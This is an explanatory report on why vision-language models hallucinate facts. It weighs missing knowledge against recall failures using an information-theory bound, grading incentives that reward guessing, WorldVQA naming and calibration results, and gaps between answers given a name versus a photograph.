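# Hallucination in vision-language models: missing knowledge and the limits of better reasoning

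## Background: images, stored knowledge and hallucination

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about things they have come across. Some of the answers are false but read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations and disagree about the cause.

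Suppose someone uploads a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks, "In which country is this?" The answer is Argentina. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a question that a model can get wrong even after it has recognised the glacier.

### From photograph to answer

In the most common design, the photograph passes through three parts. The vision encoder, a network trained on images, cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing it. The adapter, a much smaller network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the question as a single sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

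Venhoff and colleagues compare this adapter design with two others. Developers train "native" models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3, on images and text together from the start. In cross-attention models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, extra layers inside the language model take in the vision encoder's output.

An adapter model usually learns in three steps, described in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). First, the vision encoder trains on images and the language model trains separately on text. Training on captioned images then connects the two. Finally, the model trains on instructions and questions about pictures. So the language model may well have learned that the Perito Moreno glacier is in Argentina before it was connected to the vision encoder, and the later steps have to link that fact to what the glacier looks like.

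### Naming the thing and recalling the fact

The photograph shows no border or flag, so to answer properly, the model has to name the glacier and then recall where it is. Naming the specific thing in an image, such as a species, building or person, is called entity recognition.

Either step can fail. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A model shown a picture of Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, placed it in Beijing. When asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, the model answered that it was the Forbidden City, so the error was in naming the building. In the other example, the model agreed that the picture showed a pale tussock moth but gave the moth's native area as the East Coast of North America, when the species comes from Europe and Asia.

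If we ignore lucky guesses, the two steps multiply:

accuracy ≈ P(name) × P(fact given name)

If a model names 60% of the glaciers in a test and gets the country right for 70% of those, it scores about 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Perfect recall of the countries would raise the score only to 60%, because the model would still fail to name the other 40% of the glaciers.

Figures from *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough check of how much the lucky guesses matter. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues took 569 questions that need both steps and tried each in three forms: the original question, a question asking only for the name, and the original question with the name supplied. The product in the table below is their figures for the two separate steps multiplied together.

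| Model | Names the thing | Answers when given the name | Product | Answers the original question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 61.7% | 35.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.2% | 38.2% | 51.7% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.7% | 70.0% | 39.0% | 55.4% |

The product is 13 to 21 points lower than the real score. Part of the gap probably arises because famous buildings are easier to name and their history is easier to recall. A model should therefore do better on the things it can name than on the whole set, and the "given the name" column averages over the whole set. The rest of the gap would be correct answers reached without the correct name. For example, a model that cannot tell the Perito Moreno glacier from its neighbours might still guess Argentina from the landscape. The formula is therefore useful for finding which step is holding a model back, but it doesn't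 predict the exact score well.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A visual hallucination is a statement that the image contradicts or does not support, such as a description of two climbers on the ice when the image shows none. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world beyond the image, such as a wrong name, date or place for the thing pictured. An example is "This is in Chile" when the place pictured is in another country.

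Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, using the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality". In their examples, a model that calls apples peaches contradicts the picture, and a model that takes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids contradicts world knowledge. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) uses the terms "modality-conflicting" and "fact-conflicting". The distinction is less clear when a model gives something the wrong name. Anyone can see that the Louvre's courtyard is not a desert, so that mistake could count as either kind. Mukden Palace is a clearer case of missing knowledge, because someone who never learned its name can't work it out by looking.

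Many authors use "hallucination" for only one of the two kinds. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for answers that conflict with the visual evidence. *OmniHallu* (2026) likewise defines it as output that contradicts or misrepresents the input, and traces it to "insufficient perception and reasoning". Missing knowledge can hardly show up as a cause under this definition, because placing the glacier in Chile contradicts nothing in the photograph. Much of the disagreement over causes starts with this difference in definition. One group finds that hallucination comes from poor perception, another that it comes from missing facts, and each may be right about the errors it counted.

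In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that every use of the word "hallucination" assumes a reference for what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. They say a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning until its author states both.

### How researchers measure each kind

The oldest of the standard measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built to count objects that a caption mentions and the image lacks. It has two versions:

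- per object: absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- per caption: captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

One captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a *bench*", but the image contained no bench. One of the three objects mentioned was absent, so the caption's per-object CHAIR score is 0.33 and its per-caption score is 1. CHAIR checks only 80 everyday kinds of object, and its scores depend heavily on how the request is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an absent object. The figure was 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", which drew longer answers.

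Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable test. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of them name an object that is absent. Testers choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The last kind is the hardest, for example a question about a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop and a mouse. In an early test with randomly chosen absent objects, the model mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and got 53% right. Researchers still use POPE, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

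The CHAIR and POPE benchmarks are of little use for studying missing knowledge because they test for common objects. Almost any current model has learned what a chair is, so a wrong answer about a chair must have another cause.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models follow an image that contradicts their expectations. It contains 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which the researchers edited to change the right answer. In one case, they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, had correctly put Delaware farthest north without a map, and it gave the same answer with the altered map. A model's language prior is the answer it would expect from text alone. On the strictest score, which requires a correct answer for every version of the image, GPT-4V reached about 31%, compared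 with about 16% for random answering.

To test knowledge, researchers use short factual questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. SimpleVQA has 2,025 of them, and its graders mark each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best model in the 2025 paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly and 41.2% incorrectly, and did not attempt 6.0%. Plain accuracy scores may encourage models to decline this rarely, because an unanswered question earns no more credit than a wrong answer.

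*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests the naming step by itself. For each of its 3,500 questions, a model must identify what is pictured, and the answer must be specific, so "dog" is marked wrong for a Bichon Frise. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.4%. The score is low partly because the team removed every question that all five of its trial models answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues treat naming as a matter of memory, so "missing knowledge" can mean that a model lacks a fact, such as that Perito Moreno is in Argentina, or that it lacks the link between the name and the glacier's appearance.

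### What it means for a model to hold a fact

Internal knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is the information a model can draw from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without search or other tools. Researchers can't read facts off the weights as they would from a list, so they mostly infer what knowledge a model contains from its output.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical, text-only test of whether a model has encoded a fact. The researchers cut off a Wikipedia passage just before the fact and have the model either continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. They sample eight responses to each task. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct, which means the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context. The test for knowing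 a fact is stricter. The model has to pass four questions, two in each direction, because a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig may still fail when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

A recall failure is an error on a fact that the model's weights encode but that the model doesn't produce when asked. Calderon and colleagues use the term only for facts the model can't recall even when it reasons first. Images can cause recall failures in another way. Asked which country a glacier is in, a model may correctly answer "Argentina" when the question names the glacier but "Chile" when it has only a photograph.

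A pass on this test is good evidence that the weights hold the fact. It is harder to show that a fact is missing, since a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right prompt, a possibility Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

### Thinking and reinforcement learning

Thinking is text that a model writes before its answer. A user can prompt for it by asking the model to work step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), or developers can train the model to do it by default. Thinking affects the answer because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the model has written "this looks like the Perito Moreno Glacier", the next step resembles an ordinary written question about a named place. A wrong name also carries forward into later steps. Thinking adds no outside information, so any gain has to come from making better use of the weights and the photograph.

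Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model's weights. The model samples several answers to a training question, an automatic check compares each one with a known solution, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model answers the glacier question eight times, writing "Argentina" twice and "Chile" six times. Training then shifts probability towards whatever led to the two correct answers. If all eight answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and in the common versions that compare answers within a group, the model learns nothing from the question. The method works mainly on answers the model can already produce some of the time.

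The effect of reinforcement learning on hallucination also depends on what the reward measures. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues studied captioning models, including some trained with an older form of reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to human-written captions. Several of these models hallucinated more as a result. In one model, TopDown, the share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, even as its similarity score improved. The researchers suspected that the similarity score did not penalise invented objects enough. A reward based on checking the final answer is stricter, but it still doesn't assess the sentences before the answer unless developers add a check for them.

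### The claim and its two rivals

This report examines the claim that many hallucinations happen because the model's weights lack the name or fact needed to answer the question. On this view, thinking and reinforcement learning don't fix those errors because they improve how a model reasons, not what it knows. One rival explanation is that the weights usually do contain the fact, but the model fails to recall it when shown the image. The other is that the model's language prior overrides what the image shows.

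## The view that the model lacks the knowledge

One of the photographs in WorldVQA, the naming test introduced above, shows a flower, and the question asks for its name. The answer is freesia. The word comes from a person's surname, so a model that never learned it can't work it out from the petals. The view that missing knowledge causes many hallucinations starts from cases like this, and the argument for it has four steps:

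1. Neither the image nor the question contains the answer.
2. Without search or other tools, the model can then get the answer only from its weights.
3. Thinking rearranges what the image, the question and the weights supply, and brings in nothing from outside.
4. So a model can't think up a fact that is absent from all three, except by inferring it from other facts or by luck.

The argument fits names and dates well, because they are mostly arbitrary. It fits "In which country is this glacier?" less well, because the ice, the forest and the shape of the mountains are all evidence about the country. It doesn't apply to "How many people are standing on the ice?", because the photograph contains the answer. The view therefore concerns factual hallucination and failures to name things, and doesn't explain most visual hallucination.

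### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

The claim that thinking brings in no information from outside can be stated exactly, and in that form it follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The inequality uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures in bits how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. I(A;B) is zero if A and B are independent.

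Let F be the fact, W the model's weights, X its input (the image and the question) and Y its answer. F must have several possible values, as a stranger's birthday does. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the uncertainty about F is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

The model computes Y from W and X, plus some random draws when it picks each token. The random draws have nothing to do with the stranger's birthday. So for anyone who already has W and X, the answer Y adds no information about F, which means that I(F;Y | W,X) = 0. The information that W, X and Y together carry about F can be split up in two ways:

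I(F;W,X,Y) = I(F;W,X) + I(F;Y | W,X) = I(F;W,X)

I(F;W,X,Y) = I(F;Y) + I(F;W,X | Y) ≥ I(F;Y)

Putting the two lines together gives

I(F;Y) ≤ I(F;W,X)

Thinking before answering doesn't change this limit. If T is the text the model generates before its answer, the model also produces T from W, X and random draws, so the same steps give I(F;Y) ≤ I(F;T,Y) ≤ I(F;W,X). The limit is the same however long T is, and it also applies to a vote over many separate attempts.

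However long the model reasons, its answer can't contain more information about the stranger's birthday than the weights and the input carry. If they carry none, the limit is zero bits, and any date the model gives will be right one time in 365 on average. If the weights hold only the month, the limit rises to about 3.6 bits, and the best possible guess is right about one time in 30.

Lucky guesses are compatible with the inequality, because mutual information measures whether the answer depends on the fact, and a blind guess sometimes matches the fact without depending on it. Inference is also compatible with it. Suppose a model has learned that the Perito Moreno Glacier is in Los Glaciares National Park and that the park is in Argentina, but has never read a sentence that puts the glacier in Argentina. Its weights still carry information about the country, and thinking may join the two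 facts. The argument therefore works only if "absent" means that the model holds nothing that bears on the answer, which is a much stronger condition than never having read the answer.

The vision encoder can further limit what better reasoning can correct. In the adapter design, the language model receives the image only as the encoder's output, so if the encoder drops a detail of a bird's plumage, reasoning about that output can't restore it. A model that can use a tool to crop the photograph and encode it again could recover the detail.

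The inequality assumes fixed weights, so it does not directly cover reinforcement learning, which changes them. The automatic check has access to the right answer, so its verdicts add outside information, but very slowly when the model is guessing blindly. A right-or-wrong verdict on a random guess at a birthday provides about 0.03 bits on average, out of the 8.5 needed to identify the date. The verdict also concerns only the person in that training question, so the limit is unchanged for facts unrelated to anything in the training questions.

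### The inequality is only a ceiling

A model may use far less information than its weights and input contain. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1 and the question contains everything needed to work it out. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the task is hard partly because the model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters.

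Thinking fixed that error because the information was already there. But even when the information is there, sometimes no feasible amount of thinking would help. Kalai and colleagues mention requests to decrypt a message, where the input may determine the answer but no practical computation can find it.

The inequality can't show that any particular error comes from missing knowledge, because a recall failure would look the same. Attributing an error to missing knowledge requires separate evidence that the weights and the input carry too little information about the answer.

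### Why the model answers anyway

A gap in knowledge doesn't by itself explain a false statement, because a model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a plausible but false one. Kalai and colleagues trace this behaviour first to pretraining, in which developers train a model to imitate a huge body of text, and then to the way developers test and tune models afterwards. Their examples are all text, but their mathematical analysis also applies to models that take images.

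#### Imitating text with gaps

Text that raises the subject of someone's birthday usually goes on to give a date. A model that imitates such text well will also give a date, including for people it has never read about. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, and any statement with a probability above 1/|E| counts as valid, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

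err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err_valid is the share of statements it misjudges in the yes-or-no task, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the model has never seen, no pattern separates true dates from false ones, so err_valid is close to 1/2 and err is close to 1. The term |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

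The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the training text and the model's output fall among the statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. If the two frequencies differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model match the training text more closely, so pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because that answer makes up little of the training text.

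How many errors this produces depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked the error rate to the facts that appear only once, and the 2025 paper extends that result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Both build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection of text contains ten birthday notices: five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two other people. Two of the ten notices are for people who appear once, so Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further notices would be for people who haven't appeared yet.

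If sr is this share of one-time facts (the "singleton rate") and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a perfectly calibrated model, the error rate must be at least about 19% for a billion training examples. This lower bound falls to about 8% for a million examples, and for ten thousand it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as strong as possible when the training set is large.

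The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others it never mentioned, and the errors come from those unmentioned facts. The result does not mean that models get wrong the facts they have read once, since a model can memorise a birthday from a single notice.

The bound also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing other facts doesn't help. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the same bounds, the 2023 paper's version of this assumption is that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays and many names, but not for the location of a glacier, since a model that has read about Patagonia can rule out most of the world. *Innovation* also points out that the 2023 guarantee has an error term that grows with the size of the training text, and that it no longer guarantees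 anything once the text is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements missing from the text.

Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every other question. Their result covers models that have only been pretrained, and developers could in principle train those models afterwards not to guess.

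#### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly don't train hallucination out of models because of how they grade them. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 3% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.03, so declining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade this way. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

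They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence level t, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper), and 9 points at t = 0.9. Setting t = 0 gives ordinary grading, in which any guess is worth making.

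The rule helps only if the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer would answer every question even at t = 0.9. A later section covers whether developers can train models to decline at the right moments.

### WorldVQA: a test of naming

WorldVQA is the most direct test of whether vision-language models know what things are called. Researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tried to make it test only recognition. Its 3,500 questions don't require arithmetic, reading text in the image or linking several facts. Annotators chose images without labels or watermarks, and another person had to answer each question without seeing the solution. The team also removed images that closely matched ones in two large public collections, LAION and Common Crawl, so that models couldn't repeat a memorised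 caption.

The answers include the Cape of Good Hope, the EgyptAir logo, and a small Asian bird called the chestnut shortwing. About 36% of the questions are in Chinese and the rest in English. The overall scores exclude the 500 questions about famous people because several companies' models refuse to identify faces for privacy reasons.

The table gives results for six of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting the correct and declined answers. The last column applies the penalty rule at t = 0.5, which deducts one point for each wrong answer.

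| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Points per 100 questions with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | −4.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | −23.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | −38.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | −34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% | −53.0 |

All six models would have scored higher under the penalty by answering "I don't know" to every question. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 is more accurate, but GPT-5.1 declined to answer three times as often and scores higher under the penalty. This is the pattern that Kalai and colleagues describe, although the models were not told about a penalty and might have declined more often if they had been.

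Zhou and colleagues also report an F-score, which is intended to penalise both excessive refusal and excessive guessing but still rewards a lot of guessing. If a model attempts *a* out of *N* questions and gets *c* right, the score is 2c/(N + a), and one more attempt raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5.2 has an F-score of 28.7%, so any guess with more than about a one-in-seven chance of being right would raise its expected score.

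Some answers in the "wrong" column are true but too general to be marked correct, such as "flower" for a freesia, so they aren't hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues say that models often fall back on such words for plants, animals and cultural objects, but they don't report how often. The rate of false names is therefore lower than the table suggests, by an unknown amount.

#### How much the design sets the scores

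The absolute scores depend partly on how Zhou and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped those that all five trial models got right and randomly removed some of the other easy ones. In the final set, 28% of the questions are ones that none of the five could answer. If one of those five is also in the results, its score could hardly go above 72%. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that it can name only 47% of the things people photograph.

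Comparisons between models are safer, with some reservations. Gemini 3 Pro helped screen the questions by checking whether each image supported its answer, which may have removed some images that it found hard to identify. Moonshot drew the first set of things to name from its own internal word lists and used GPT and Kimi models to suggest more. The grading looks sound, since the OpenAI model that did it agreed with human graders on 157 of the 160 answers they checked.

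#### Rarer things are harder to name

The strongest evidence in WorldVQA for missing knowledge is that harder questions tend to be about rarer things. Zhou and colleagues estimated how common each thing is from its rank in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a project that collects captioned images from the web. Questions that all or most of the five trial models answered correctly are mainly about common things, and the subjects become rarer as fewer models answer correctly. People had rechecked the hardest questions for unclear images and wrong reference answers, so poor images probably don't explain much of the trend.

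Larger models also score higher than smaller ones in the same family. Qwen3-VL-235B got 23.5% right and the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B got 17.7%. GLM-4.6V got 19.0% and its lighter Flash version got 14.8%. This would make sense if larger models can store more names, although they tend to be better at other things too.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from "genuine knowledge scarcity". The evidence makes that likely for many of the questions but doesn't establish it for any particular one. A model that saw a bird's name twice in training may have stored it too weakly to produce it on demand, and the question would look just as hard as if the model had never seen the name. Text models do have recall failures of this kind. The results by subject also don't entirely fit the paper's description of models as "pop-culture savvy" but shallow on nature. Claude Opus 4.5 had its lowest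 F-score on entertainment, at 29.0%, compared with 32.5% on nature.

#### Models are far too sure of the names they give

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested how closely five models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%, then grouped the answers by stated confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups given more weight. A model that claimed 95% confidence on every question and got 47% right would have a calibration error of 48 points.

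They also measured a slope, which shows how much accuracy rises as stated confidence rises. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Calibration error | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3% | 0.396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 64.8% | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 69.0% | 0.252 |

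Gemini 3 Pro claimed at least 95% confidence on more than 85% of the questions. If it followed the penalty rule at t = 0.9, it would still answer nearly all of them and lose 9 points for each mistake. The slopes are all positive, so the models' confidence carries some information about what they know. For Kimi K2.5, for example, accuracy rises by about 5.5 points with each 10-point rise in confidence.

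Comparing the two Qwen models gives a rough estimate of the effect of thinking. The version trained to think has a slightly smaller calibration error than the other and almost the same slope, which suggests that thinking did little to help the model tell the names it knew from the ones it didn't. This is only one pair of models, and their training may differ in other ways.

These results are compatible with the claim that pretraining produces well-calibrated models, because Kalai and colleagues describe the probabilities inside a model fresh from pretraining, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the confidence that finished models expressed in words. Later training can make the two differ. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Zhou and colleagues suspect that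 training data contains too few examples of uncertainty and that later training favours assertive answers. They didn't test this, and they say they have not yet fully measured how different kinds of reinforcement learning affect calibration on naming questions.

### Later scores

Scores on WorldVQA have risen since January 2026, though slowly for some companies. *Seed2.0*, a release page from ByteDance's AI laboratory, ByteDance Seed, lists GPT-5.4 at 30.2% and Seed2.0 Pro at 49.9%. *Seed2.1*, the page for the next release, lists GPT-5.5 at 34.6% and Seed2.1 Pro at 53.0%. Both pages list Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 44%, slightly below Moonshot's January figure for Gemini 3 Pro.

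Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports higher scores for some models, but on a variant labelled "ForceAnswer". Moonshot doesn't define the label, which presumably means that models had to answer. GPT-5.5 scored 38.5% on this variant, about four points more than in ByteDance's test. Forced guesses could explain the difference, since some will be right, but the two companies may also have run the model with different settings.

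The same page has scores for MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, so readers can compare reasoning about images with knowing what is in them.

| Model | MathVision, without tools | WorldVQA ForceAnswer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.8% | 56.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 39.1% |

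The top three models are within two points on the mathematics problems but 15 points apart on naming. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first of the five models in mathematics and third in naming. These gaps would be hard to explain if better reasoning were enough to produce the names. However, the models also differ in size and training data, and the scores can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol never learned the names it missed or learned them but couldn't connect them to the photographs.

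## The view that the model has the knowledge but cannot reach it

The main evidence that many hallucinations are recall failures comes from questions that a model answers correctly when the subject is named, but wrongly when the subject is shown only in a photograph. If the weights hold the fact but the photograph does not trigger its recall, a better way of using the same weights could fix the error.

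### The same question with a name and with a photograph

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap using 15,395 images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. The researchers asked each model to name the subject of each image and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked factual questions in two forms, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?"

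| Model | Subjects named correctly | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the image | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 18 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (CLIP encoder) | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (SigLIP encoder) | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4 |

Every model did worse with the image, although it had the same weights in both conditions and could name everyone and everything in the test. When the question asked for a subject's spouse or parent, the models often answered with the subject's own name, as if they had identified the subject but not gone on to recall the relative. Images helped with a few questions, such as when a French team shirt indicates a player's language.

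*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter. It kept a question only if the model could name the thing pictured and could answer correctly when given both the image and the name. It also dropped questions that the model got right when the image was random pixels. On the remaining questions, seven models averaged 84.7% with the name and an uninformative image, but only 42.1% with the real image and no name. Some answers that passed the filter must have been lucky or unstable, which would explain why the first figure is below 100%, but the shortfall from 100% was almost four times as large with the image alone.

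The widest gap in that study was in simple arithmetic. The models scored 98.7% on sums such as "5 + 17" and 31.3% when an image of a handwritten digit replaced the first number. This task needs no stored fact about a person or place, so the models may have a general difficulty using what they have recognised.

A correct answer to the named question doesn't prove that the weights hold the fact, as Vo and colleagues note about their own version of the test. The model may have guessed, and the name may have helped, since "Perito Moreno" sounds Spanish. But guessing is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one Ashok and colleagues found.

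### Where the lookup happens

Venhoff and colleagues propose a mechanism for the gap. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately.

Earlier research on text models found that they recall facts in two stages:

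1. In the early layers, the MLPs at the words that name the subject add facts about it. By the end of "Perito Moreno Glacier", the model's internal representation of those words includes information such as the country.
2. In the middle and late layers, the model picks out the fact that the question asks for and carries it to the last token, where the answer begins.

A photograph comes with no such words, and some models identify its subject only in their middle or late layers. While a model computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the early MLPs can't process an identity that forms after them. The later layers have different weights and may not be able to supply the fact.

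The idea comes from work on text. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first work out that the performer is John Lennon. They took prompts that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately, and copied an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the model could try the lookup again. For up to 66% of these prompts, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could repair, because it counts the best choice of layers for each prompt. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that text models don't always resolve the steps in order, but the exceptions appeared in questions with three or four steps, not in those with two.

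### Fourteen models against their text versions

Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 vision-language models on questions that GPT-4.1 wrote about the subjects of Wikipedia images. Each model first had to name the subject, and the researchers discarded the question if the model failed. They continued until every model had answered 1,000 valid questions.

For the adapter and cross-attention models, they asked the text backbone (the language model the system was built from) the same questions, with the name in text. Native models have no separate backbone, so the comparison is with the same model given the name in text.

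| Model | Design | Name in text | Photograph | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | −18 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | −17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | −11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | −16 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | −12 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | −2 |
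| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | +4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | −3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | −5 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the photograph. The four LLaVA models lost more than a third of their backbones' accuracy, while the two Gemma 3 models lost none. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points despite having 124 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the gap. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL did well because its developers trained it on more than four trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, but they didn't test this.

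The comparison is less reliable for the adapter models, because training a language model to accept images can change its weights. A LLaVA model may therefore have forgotten some of what its backbone knew. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues found an 18-point gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B when they compared the model with itself.

### Looking inside the models

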